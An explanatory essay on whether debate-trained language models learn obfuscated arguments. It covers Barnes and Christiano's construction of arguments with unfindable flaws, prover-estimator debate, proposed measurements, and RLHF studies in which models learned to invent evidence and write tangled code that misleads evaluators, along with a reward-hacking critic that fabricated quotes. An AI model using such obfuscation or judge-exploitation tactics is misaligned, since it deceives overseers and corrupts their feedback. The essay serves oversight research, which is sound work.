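# Do language models trained to debate learn to obfuscate?

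## What is an obfuscated argument, and why ask whether training produces it?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check unaided. Two models argue over a question before a judge, a person or another model, who usually has less skill or less information than either debater. The judge's verdict determines the debaters' rewards, which are zero-sum. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback when people lack the time and expertise to grade their work.

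Debate rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than truths. In 2020, researchers who had people debate each other described how a liar could still win, by building a long argument for a false answer with a flaw that nobody, including the liar, can find. They called this an obfuscated argument. Theorists have worked on the problem ever since, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a major obstacle for earlier attempts at provably correct debate rules. Nobody has yet settled whether language models learn to make such arguments when training rewards them for winning.

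### How the game works

Both debaters see the question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. (Many later versions split the work, so that a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it.)

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob leads until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Without hearing the full case for either place, the judge has followed one series of objections and replies to a fact small enough to check. That series counts as evidence because two strong opponents chose it.

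The same method works on long calculations. Suppose Alice claims a result after 200 steps of computation and also gives the intermediate result after step 100. If the final result is wrong, one of the two halves contains an error. Bob says which half, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and after at most eight rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. The main theorem of the 2018 paper relies on this kind of reasoning. With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle every question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. A judge who only grades finished answers can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

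For real debaters, Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they called its truth in any particular setting an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, makes a similar assumption, that telling the truth is easier for the agent than lying, and leaves open whether this holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. The rules let debaters choose their own answers and agree with each other, so they should give a false answer only when doing so is rewarded.

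### Why debate is a training method

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train a model, rather than as an exchange between two chatbots for a user to read. They call alignment "a training-time problem", and in their scheme the finished model can state its answer without a debate. The verdicts from many training debates will still have shaped its habits, for better or worse.

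The method for this is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. In self-play, the opponent is the same model or a copy of it, so every improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. Go and chess programs became very strong this way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) applies this method to pretrained models that play a debate game, with human raters answering only the few queries the judge has to make.

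Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use best-of-N instead, which draws N outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one that scores highest. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses it to test debate rules before training. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits this baseline to Michael and colleagues (2023).

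Irving and colleagues conceded that training superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous", and they devoted a section of their paper to the problem. They relied on each debater's opponent to expose misleading statements. Self-play helps by keeping the debaters equally strong, whereas a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Their own experiment was too simple to test this. Two search procedures, which used no language and learned nothing, took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a fixed image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

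### A flaw that neither side can find

Equal strength turned out not to be enough. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played every part. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would reason carefully but know little physics. The team changed the rules as they encountered dishonest tactics. They made evasive debaters set out explicit claims and objections. To stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their words, they introduced cross-examination, in which a copy or a teammate of the speaker has to explain a statement without knowing where the debate went next. They had no similar fix for obfuscation.

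In Barnes and Christiano's account, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A few bad steps, perhaps only one, make the argument invalid, but it is too large for anyone to find the flaw just by looking around. Neither debater knows where the flaw is, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The honest debater must also have no way to convince the judge that any flaw would be easy to point out.

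Prime numbers give the clearest example. Fast tests can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that such a number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that each interval contains no factors. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to make real progress towards factoring the number, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on that being infeasible. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice, because a proof that the primality test works looks quite different from a list of claims about intervals. They worried more about the physics arguments because they could see no such difference there.

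A debater can hide a flaw from herself by building her argument so that she never learns where the flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, she starts from the answer she has to defend and picks a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about even odds if it is wrong. She asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it supports her answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way. The construction is exact in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, she chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false and she doesn't know which. She can split each claim again with a new even-odds statement, which leaves one falsehood among four claims, then among eight. After eight rounds of splitting there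 are 256 claims, each with about a 0.4% chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The support for this strong claim consists of worked examples. When a reader asked in the comments whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the error, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes and Christiano also thought the tactic was less obviously useful in free-flowing debates, where a dishonest debater can already use ambiguity and misdirection.

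### Two hundred steps

An argument for a false answer might have 200 steps, one of which is false. The conclusion follows only if all 200 hold. Neither debater knows which step is false, and the judge has time to check only one.

In the earlier calculation, Bob knew where the error was, so eight rounds of halving were enough to isolate it. Here halving doesn't help, because he would have to guess which half contains the error at every round. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of picking the false one. In the other 99.5% of debates, the judge examines a sound step and the liar appears to be right. Bob could check every step himself, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this would eliminate the saving that made recursive debate attractive.

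Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile as obfuscated ones, so a judge can't simply distrust long arguments. When Barnes and Christiano diagrammed honest arguments for their physics problems, each diagram had around 30 nodes with less than half the argument expanded, and an error in any of a large number of nodes could have undermined the whole argument. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 100% versus 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to expect of a judge. Honest arguments are long partly because experts often know an answer through experience and intuition, and have to construct an explanation for laypeople afterwards.

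A judge may have to distinguish the flawed argument from a sound one that also has 200 steps. A judge who starts at even odds, checks one random step and finds it correct should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.1%. Twenty correct steps bring it to 52.6%, and a hundred to 66.7%. The critic makes the same complaint in both debates, that there is a mistake somewhere but it is impossible to say where, and is right only about the flawed argument.

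Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0. If the judge accepts any argument whose checked step holds up, an honest proposer earns 1 on average and an obfuscating one earns 0.995, so the incentive to be honest is 0.005. If the judge instead rejects every long argument that the critic doubts, both proposers earn 0 and have no incentive to be honest, while the critic is rewarded for doubting everything.

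A long argument can still be checked by sampling if its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If at least 20 of 200 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, checking 20 steps at random would expose a false argument about nine times in ten. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify arguments that are small or robust in this sense, but they believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. In complexity theory terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial-time computation shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA, roughly the problems for which a debater could write out the whole proof for a checker to read.

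One response, proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is to have the critic estimate how likely each step is to be false instead of finding the flaw. The proposer is rewarded for showing that an estimate is too high or too low. In the 200-step example, the critic gives each step a 0.5% chance of being false. The proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will almost certainly contest a true step, where the critic's estimate is off by only half a percentage point.

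The protocol can reject honest arguments. An honest proposer is guaranteed to win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion cannot be swung by small shifts in the probabilities of its steps. A chain that needs all 200 of its steps is unstable, because a judge could have only 0.5% doubt about each step and still be certain that the chain is broken somewhere. If a proposer has only an argument like that, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and since true and false arguments of this kind look so alike to the judge, it is hard to see what else such a rule could do.

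### From existence to training

Obfuscated arguments exist at least in mathematics, and evidence from some physics problems suggests they exist there too. This doesn't show that training will produce them. People found the strategy by thinking about the game, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model wrote when it won. A model therefore has to produce something like an obfuscated argument by chance before reward can make it common, and it may find simpler ways of winning first.

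Brown-Cohen and colleagues lean towards expecting training to produce obfuscation. They call it "a likely attractor state in some settings" because it "emerged naturally" in the 2020 debates. They may well be right, but they are guessing about machine learning from how people behaved. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, give a reason for caution about such inferences. In their prover-estimator experiments, agents drifted into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into play that conveyed no information, even though the game's equilibrium incentives favoured other behaviour. If gradient-based training can fail to reach the honest equilibrium that theory predicts, it can presumably also fail to find a sophisticated dishonest strategy.

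The empirical question is therefore whether rewarding a model for winning debates makes it produce obfuscated arguments more often than it did before training. This baseline matters because an untrained debater may already produce long, tangled and wrong arguments through incompetence. Experimenters also need criteria that separate obfuscation from bluffing, and obfuscation may stay rare until models are far more capable than their judges. Suitable test questions are scarce too, and *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could obfuscate successfully.

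*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a large model that has already been trained on debate verdicts, using hard mathematics questions. Whether such training produces obfuscated arguments could matter a lot for AI safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), outlines how a developer might one day argue that an AI research agent inside the company will not sabotage its work. In that argument, debate training is supposed to make the agent honest up to a small error rate, and one of the key assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

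If training rarely produces obfuscated arguments, a developer could treat the bad verdicts they cause as noise and hope to keep them within a tolerable error rate. But if training reliably produces such arguments, the errors grow as the debaters improve, on questions where the developer has no answer key to check the verdicts against.

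## How can obfuscation be told apart from bluffing, padding and hidden evidence?

Some researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" more strictly than others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the problem in passing as arguments that persuade but are difficult for the judge to evaluate. That covers nearly every successful lie, since a judge who could easily evaluate the lie would have rejected it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the problem much more narrowly, as an argument in which one sub-claim is false and neither debater knows which. This is consistent with the 2020 description. Buhl and colleagues also require that neither debater can feasibly find the flaw.

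The definition of obfuscation matters because trained debaters also learn cruder tricks, such as using bold type and capital letters. If winning that way counts as obfuscation, then training certainly produces it, but the word no longer describes the problem that worried people in 2020.

### Four conditions

In the stricter sense, an argument is obfuscated if it meets four conditions:

1. The judge accepts a false claim on the strength of it.
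2. Each step looks sound to anyone who checks that step alone.
3. An opponent of similar ability, with the same information and a similar computing budget, cannot locate the flaw, even if it knows that the claim is false.
4. Honest arguments of the same kind look just like it, so the judge cannot simply discount arguments of that form.

The judge's acceptance is the easiest of these to measure, but it reveals very little on its own. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions a consultancy experiment in which an AI judge believed the model arguing to it about 90% of the time. Such a judge would accept most false claims even if the arguments for them were bad.

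*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a better statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when the two always agree and around 0 when they are unrelated, so a judge gets no credit for saying yes to everything. The paper treats a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors. But obfuscation would also lower the coefficient, because the judge would accept more false claims. A fall therefore shows that the verdicts have got worse but doesn't identify the cause.

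In an obfuscated argument, the inferences have to look sound as well as the statements. Barnes and Christiano drew their physics arguments as trees and counted an argument as flawed if an answer in the tree was clearly wrong, or if the claims beneath an answer did not imply it. A judge who inspects the step must be unable to spot either kind of mistake. A step that nobody can understand doesn't qualify, because a judge who looks at it at least learns that it is unclear.

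Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one model writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. Suppose the program then crashes about once a week. Both models have evidence of a bug, but neither can find it. A reviewer with a thousand times the computing power might find it, but that doesn't help a judge watching a debate between equals. They apply a similar standard to their own protocol, in which an honest debater should be able to win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

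An obfuscated argument only has to look honest to the judge. In the comments under their post, Barnes and Christiano accept that such an argument might look suspicious to an expert opponent. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but it comes from experience and the judge can't check it. The resemblance condition fails only if the opponent can explain the suspicion in a way the judge can assess.

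### Does the author have to be ignorant too?

In the 2020 description, neither debater knows where the flaw is. Other descriptions leave open whether the debater who made the argument knows. The abstract of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper mentions only the opponent's position, in which a dishonest strategy that takes little computation forces the honest side to solve an intractable problem. Guan and Hou describe a flaw that is easy to produce and extremely hard to refute.

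If an opponent is a copy of an argument's author with the same computing budget and can't find a flaw in the argument, the author usually doesn't know about the flaw either. The copy could discover anything the author could by rereading the argument. The exception is an author who put the flaw there deliberately.

Cryptography makes this possible. Suppose the author in the earlier prime number example multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and claims that the product is prime. The opponent still can't tell which supporting claim is false, but the author can because it chose the factors.

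The judge reads the same transcript and gives the same reward whether or not the argument's author knows where the flaw is. The author's knowledge therefore makes no difference to whether training corrupts verdicts, and for that question it seems better to treat ignorance as a common feature of obfuscated arguments than as a fifth condition.

Whether a model knows where the flaw in its argument is affects how easily it can be caught. A model that planted the flaw might reveal it in its private reasoning or under cross-examination. If the model instead made a series of plausible claims and never found out which was false, it has no such knowledge to reveal, so tools that look for signs of deliberate lying might miss it too.

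### Six invented arguments

Suppose two debaters are arguing about a lease. The proposer bluffs by inventing a quotation from clause 14 that says the tenant must pay for a new roof, when the clause is about pets. Both debaters have the lease, so the opponent can expose the forgery in one sentence. If the judge still sides with the proposer, the judge is at fault. Critics can bluff this way too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a trained critic that routinely invented quotations, even though the judge could read the solution it was criticizing.

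Another proposer, asked whether a footbridge can carry a crowd, replies with fourteen arguments in 4,000 words. The ninth confuses the strength of steel with that of aluminium, and the opponent notices on a quick read. That should be enough under the original rules, because Irving and colleagues specified that a debater only has to find a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters, by contrast, are penalised for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues admitted that their rule gets difficult to apply when an argument adds up many pieces of weak evidence, since refuting one of fourteen pieces still leaves thirteen. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if that confidence is overstated.

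A wall of text can also win by using up the judge's time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that sound plausible and take a long rebuttal to disprove. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. This comes closer to obfuscation, because the judge may never hear the flaw, but the opponent knows what it is and would explain it with more time.

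Emphatic language is a simpler case. Suppose a proposer declares in bold capitals that a town hall burned down in 1340 and calls the opponent's objection a disgrace, but the town's records give the date as 1430. The opponent doesn't have to search for the error, and a judge who is swayed by the capitals would probably be swayed by them in any other debate.

Suppose the judge has to decide whether a character in a novel ever goes home, but can't read the novel. The proposer quotes a real line from the book, "She never went back". The next line is "Not until the spring, anyway." An opponent with the book can quote that line too. Many debate experiments have a similar set-up. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, early ones focused on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and let the judge see only short verified quotes from the text. Verification shows that the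 words occur in the text, but a verified quote can still mislead. If the opponent doesn't have the book either, it may be unable to locate the flaw, but only because it lacks information that the proposer has. Giving it the book would solve the problem, which is why the condition about the opponent specifies equal information.

A planted flaw is not always obfuscation. Suppose a proposer plants an error in a 60-line algebra proof by setting *a* equal to *b* on line 4 and dividing by *a* − *b* on line 31. An opponent that checks the lines in order will find the mistake, so this is an ordinary lie in a technical subject. The secret primes are also a planted flaw, but the opponent can't find it, and only the odd form of the argument might warn the judge.

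The remaining argument is a 90-step calculation of how long a reservoir takes to drain. Both debaters have run a simulation and know that the answer is half what it should be, but the judge can't assess the simulation. Each step uses an approximation that looks reasonable. The opponent uses as much computation to search the argument as the proposer used to write it, but can't identify which approximation fails. Correct calculations of this kind are just as long and use approximations that look as reasonable. If the judge accepts the answer, all four conditions hold.

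### Whose failure is it?

The forged clause, the wall of text, the capitals and the clipped quotation are forms of judge exploitation, meaning that they depend on a weakness in the judge to win. An able opponent could easily refute them, and a judge who listened properly, had more time or could see the evidence would reject them. The reservoir calculation is different because the opponent has nothing useful to tell even a judge who listens well.

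Obfuscation and judge exploitation need different remedies. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as separate requirements for debate to work. Developers can reduce judge exploitation by training judges, limiting speech length or giving judges access to documents. A better judge helps against obfuscation only if it can find the flaw without the debaters, in which case there is little need for a debate.

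In a real debate, a model could make an argument whose flaw nobody can find and also write its conclusion in capitals. To find out which of these persuaded the judge, an experimenter could remove the capitals and ask the judge again.

### Length, complexity and other surface signs

Length is easy to record, but the number of steps the conclusion depends on is more informative than the number of words. Dependence matters because an argument that needs all fourteen of its steps is easier to refute than one that gives fourteen independent reasons. More necessary steps give the opponent more places to search, so their number affects whether it can find a flaw.

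Arguments can also grow longer because the question is hard or the judge prefers long answers. In preliminary runs of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* without word limits, the critic's output grew substantially, and it soon won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. A critic can win this way without hiding a flaw in its argument. To test whether extra rounds of debate helped merely by adding text, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* gave proposers without a critic a thinking budget as large as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. A study of obfuscation would need a similar control, such as a set of honest arguments as long as the false ones.

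Short transcripts can also mislead, because a recursive debate follows only one path through a much larger argument. In the prime number example, the opponent doesn't know which claim to choose even when there are only two.

Needless complexity is harder to measure than length. One can delete steps and check whether the conclusion still follows, or compare the argument with the shortest known solution. A false claim has no correct solution, so the best reference may be what the same model wrote about the same question before debate training. Extra steps might mean that the model chose sub-claims because they were uncertain. They might equally mean that it didn't know a shorter argument, or that it was translating an expert's intuition into steps a layperson can follow. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater also chooses sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater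 would say, which should make the extra steps hard to recognise.

Readability is even less closely related to obfuscation. Standard formulas score a text by the length of its sentences and words, so the scores depend on how much jargon the subject uses. The reservoir calculation could be written as 90 short, plain sentences and score as very readable. Poor readability counts slightly against obfuscation, because a judge has to understand a step to judge that it is sound, so false arguments that become harder to read during training look more like bluffing.

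A step that cites a document the judge cannot see fails the same condition, because the judge cannot inspect it and has to take it on trust. The number of such citations mostly reflects the experiment's design. It will be high in any experiment that hides the text from the judge, and honest debaters will cite the text as often as dishonest ones. It would be more revealing to give the opponent the documents and count how many false citations it catches.

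Surface features of a text are also an unreliable way to detect obfuscation. If training gave false arguments a reliable surface sign, such as being longer or more tangled than true ones, the judge could learn to reject arguments with that sign, and the condition that honest arguments look the same would fail. If obfuscation is working, false arguments should be about as long, complex and readable as true ones. A more direct test would be to mix true and false arguments on similar questions, let judges inspect a few steps of each, and see whether they can sort them better than chance.

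### Detection and localisation

The detection rate is the share of false arguments that the opponent recognises as wrong. A high rate is compatible with obfuscation, because an obfuscated argument is most troubling when the opponent knows the claim is false, perhaps from solving the problem in its own way. When the rate is low, the two debaters may share a blind spot. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years, and in such cases there may be nobody who knows there is a flaw to find. The experimenter can tell the opponent that the claim is false to test whether it could then locate the flaw.

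A critic that objects to every argument has a perfect detection rate for false ones. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* instructed its critics to argue that the solution was wrong and never concede, so their objections alone don't show whether they had noticed an error. A measure of detection must therefore also count objections to true arguments. A critic that rejects 80% of false arguments and 75% of true ones barely distinguishes between them.

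An experimenter also can't tell from the judge's verdicts whether a critic detected an error, because a critic may know the right verdict and still fail to convince the judge. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics learned to classify solutions accurately from answer keys, but improved slowly when their reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

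The localisation rate is the share of false arguments in which the opponent names the step that is actually flawed, so it is direct evidence of whether the opponent can find the flaw. This matters because, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains, a critic helps by narrowing the dispute to a part that the judge can check. An opponent that only knows there is a mistake somewhere can't do this.

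Guessing raises the rate, especially in short arguments. With four steps, a random pick is right a quarter of the time. Naming many steps also raises it, so a fair score should allow only one. The rate falls if the critic makes little effort, lacks skill, or has too few words to explain its answer. It also depends on how the experimenter divides up the argument. If a word means one thing on line 3 and another on line 20, each line may be fine alone, and the mistake is in the inference that joins them. The experimenter therefore has to number the inferences as well as the lines, and decide in advance which answers count as correct.

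Two critiques from *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* show how hard the scoring can be. A model had written a program that used a simple formula to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique considered a star with two arms of length one and calculated an average of 6, which matched the formula. The judge put the proposer's chance of being right at 59%. Another critique calculated an average of 4 for the same star and declared the formula wrong, and the judge put the proposer's chance at zero.

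The study presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail for that star. But the true average is 5, because the first move reaches the tip of one arm and getting from there to the other tip takes four more moves on average. The critic found an input on which the program fails but supported it with a wrong calculation. If experimenters used the judge's verdict to decide what counts as finding a flaw, they would give this critique full marks for its reasoning, so they have to compare the critique with the truth.

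In the same study, the critic blamed one program's search routine but could not find an input that made the program fail. It tried two inputs, conceded that the program handled both, and then suggested that a more complicated case could go wrong. The critic may have picked the right routine, but it gave the judge no specific flaw to check. When judging obfuscation, I would count this as a failure unless a judge directed to that routine could see what was wrong with it.

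A critic can find the real flaw and still lose. The critics in that study had no private scratchpad, so they often raised several mistaken objections before reaching a real flaw. The researchers note that the judge would be very suspicious of them by then. Counting such a loss as a failure to find the flaw would mistake poor presentation for obfuscation.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model writes arguments for 100 false claims before debate training and for the same claims afterwards. An equally able opponent responds to each argument, and the experimenter knows where every flaw is. The table shows two possible results, using invented numbers.

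| Out of 100 false arguments | Before training | After training, localisation falls | After training, localisation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the claim | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Opponent recognises that it is wrong | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Opponent names the flawed step | 70 | 25 | 70 |
| Opponent recognises that it is wrong but can't name the step | 10 | 55 | 10 |

Judge acceptance doubles in both cases, so an experimenter who recorded only the verdicts could not tell the cases apart. If localisation stays at 70%, the opponent misses the flaw in only 30 arguments. Even if the judge accepted all 30, it must also have accepted another 30 in which the opponent had named the right step. The model has become better at getting the judge to ignore correct objections, which is judge exploitation.

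If localisation falls to 25%, there are 55 arguments that the opponent knows are wrong but can't fault at any particular step, compared with 10 before training, which is what obfuscation would look like. But the totals don't show how many of those 55 fooled the judge. With 60 of the 100 arguments accepted, the number could be anywhere from 15 to 55. The experimenter therefore needs to record, for each argument, whether the opponent knew it was wrong, whether the opponent could locate the error, and whether the judge accepted it.

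In self-play, the fall could also have happened because training made the model a worse critic. Giving the trained critic the old arguments would settle this. If it still finds about 70 of the flaws, the arguments have changed, but if it finds only 25, the critic has become worse. The new arguments might also be gibberish, which people will notice when they inspect single steps. Finally, the experimenter needs true arguments from the trained model, to measure how often the opponent objects to them and whether the judge can tell them from the false ones.

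Without measurements like these, even an experiment inspired by obfuscation may not show whether it occurred. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no benchmark with hidden flaws, did not measure obfuscation, and kept their debates too shallow for many of the situations in which it should arise. In the sample debate they print, the estimator's guesses about each subclaim stay close to 50%, even though it can see the passage. An opponent that uncertain would probably miss ordinary mistakes too.

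## Does training a model to convince a checker teach it to mislead, when no opponent speaks?

Some experiments train a model without an opponent. The model writes an answer, a checker approves or rejects it, and training rewards approval. If the model's mistakes become harder to spot, then optimisation can at least produce hard-to-spot mistakes, which is necessary for debate training to lead to obfuscated arguments.

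Two groups ran experiments like this in 2024, and both reported that people working under a time limit were worse at catching a model's errors after the model was trained than before. Critics have since found serious faults in part of one study, and the human result in the other comes from a small pilot that its researchers call potentially flawed. Neither group tested whether an opponent as able as the model could have found the errors.

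### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, teaches a model to mislead people when nobody intends it to. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

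They used two tasks. In the reading task, from QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). The models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, were small even for 2024.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages and the other on the general preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitates a human checker fairly well. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the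 rule correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions per task. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

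Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
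| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. A lack of effort doesn't seem to explain it, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness instead of apparent correctness. The models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the larger rise came from the gap between the reward and true correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

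### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but it got better at it. Its early inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it answered a question about open-access journals wrongly and backed this with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, it sometimes began by defending answer A and ended up defending answer B, which made the deception easier to spot. After training, it defended the same answer throughout, and some of its arguments contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

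After training, the programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student evaluator wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was neatly divided into parts, and the evaluators could easily see which part was wrong. The trained model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled code, so the evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. It also wrote less code that might read past the end of a list, a mistake that evaluators look for first.

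Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the bad programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes of this type had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the RLHF model, unlike the sleeper agent, had no internal record of which programs were bad. If so, the same problem would affect attempts to detect obfuscated arguments whose flaws the debater itself can't locate. But the probe may also have failed because it was a poor one.

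### The model that couldn't read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment. The trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They found that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though the average passage has about 5,000. For 86–88% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story.

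A model in this position has little chance of learning to answer correctly, and its grader couldn't tell if it did, but both can still respond to how convincing an argument sounds. Chandna and colleagues therefore argue that the experiment was unintentionally set up to produce bluffing. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. With the general reward model, the original model's accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The control run fits less well. Rewarding correct answers did improve accuracy, so the model must have been able to learn something about which answers were right.

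Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment for the general reward model by switching to the newer Llama 3.1, showing both the model and the reward model the full story, and having the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to depend on the old model or its prompt as well as on the missing text.

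This is strong evidence against the claim that standard RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining errors are more misleading. The trained model still answers 28% of questions wrong, and Chandna and colleagues didn't show any of these wrong answers to human evaluators. People might accept them more often than the wrong answers the model gave before training, even though there are now fewer.

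*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Debate experiments had also hidden texts from judges, but those judges had other help, such as verified quotes, while Wen and colleagues' reward models had only the argument. The team also defends the study as a "model organism", a deliberately built example of a problem. One reader objected in the comments that the original paper had presented its set-up as natural, and the reader seems to be right about this.

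The programming result has held up better. The experiment cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The result also comes from ten students and one small model, and the rise in the students' error rates has a p-value of 0.049.

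### A solver with orders to cheat

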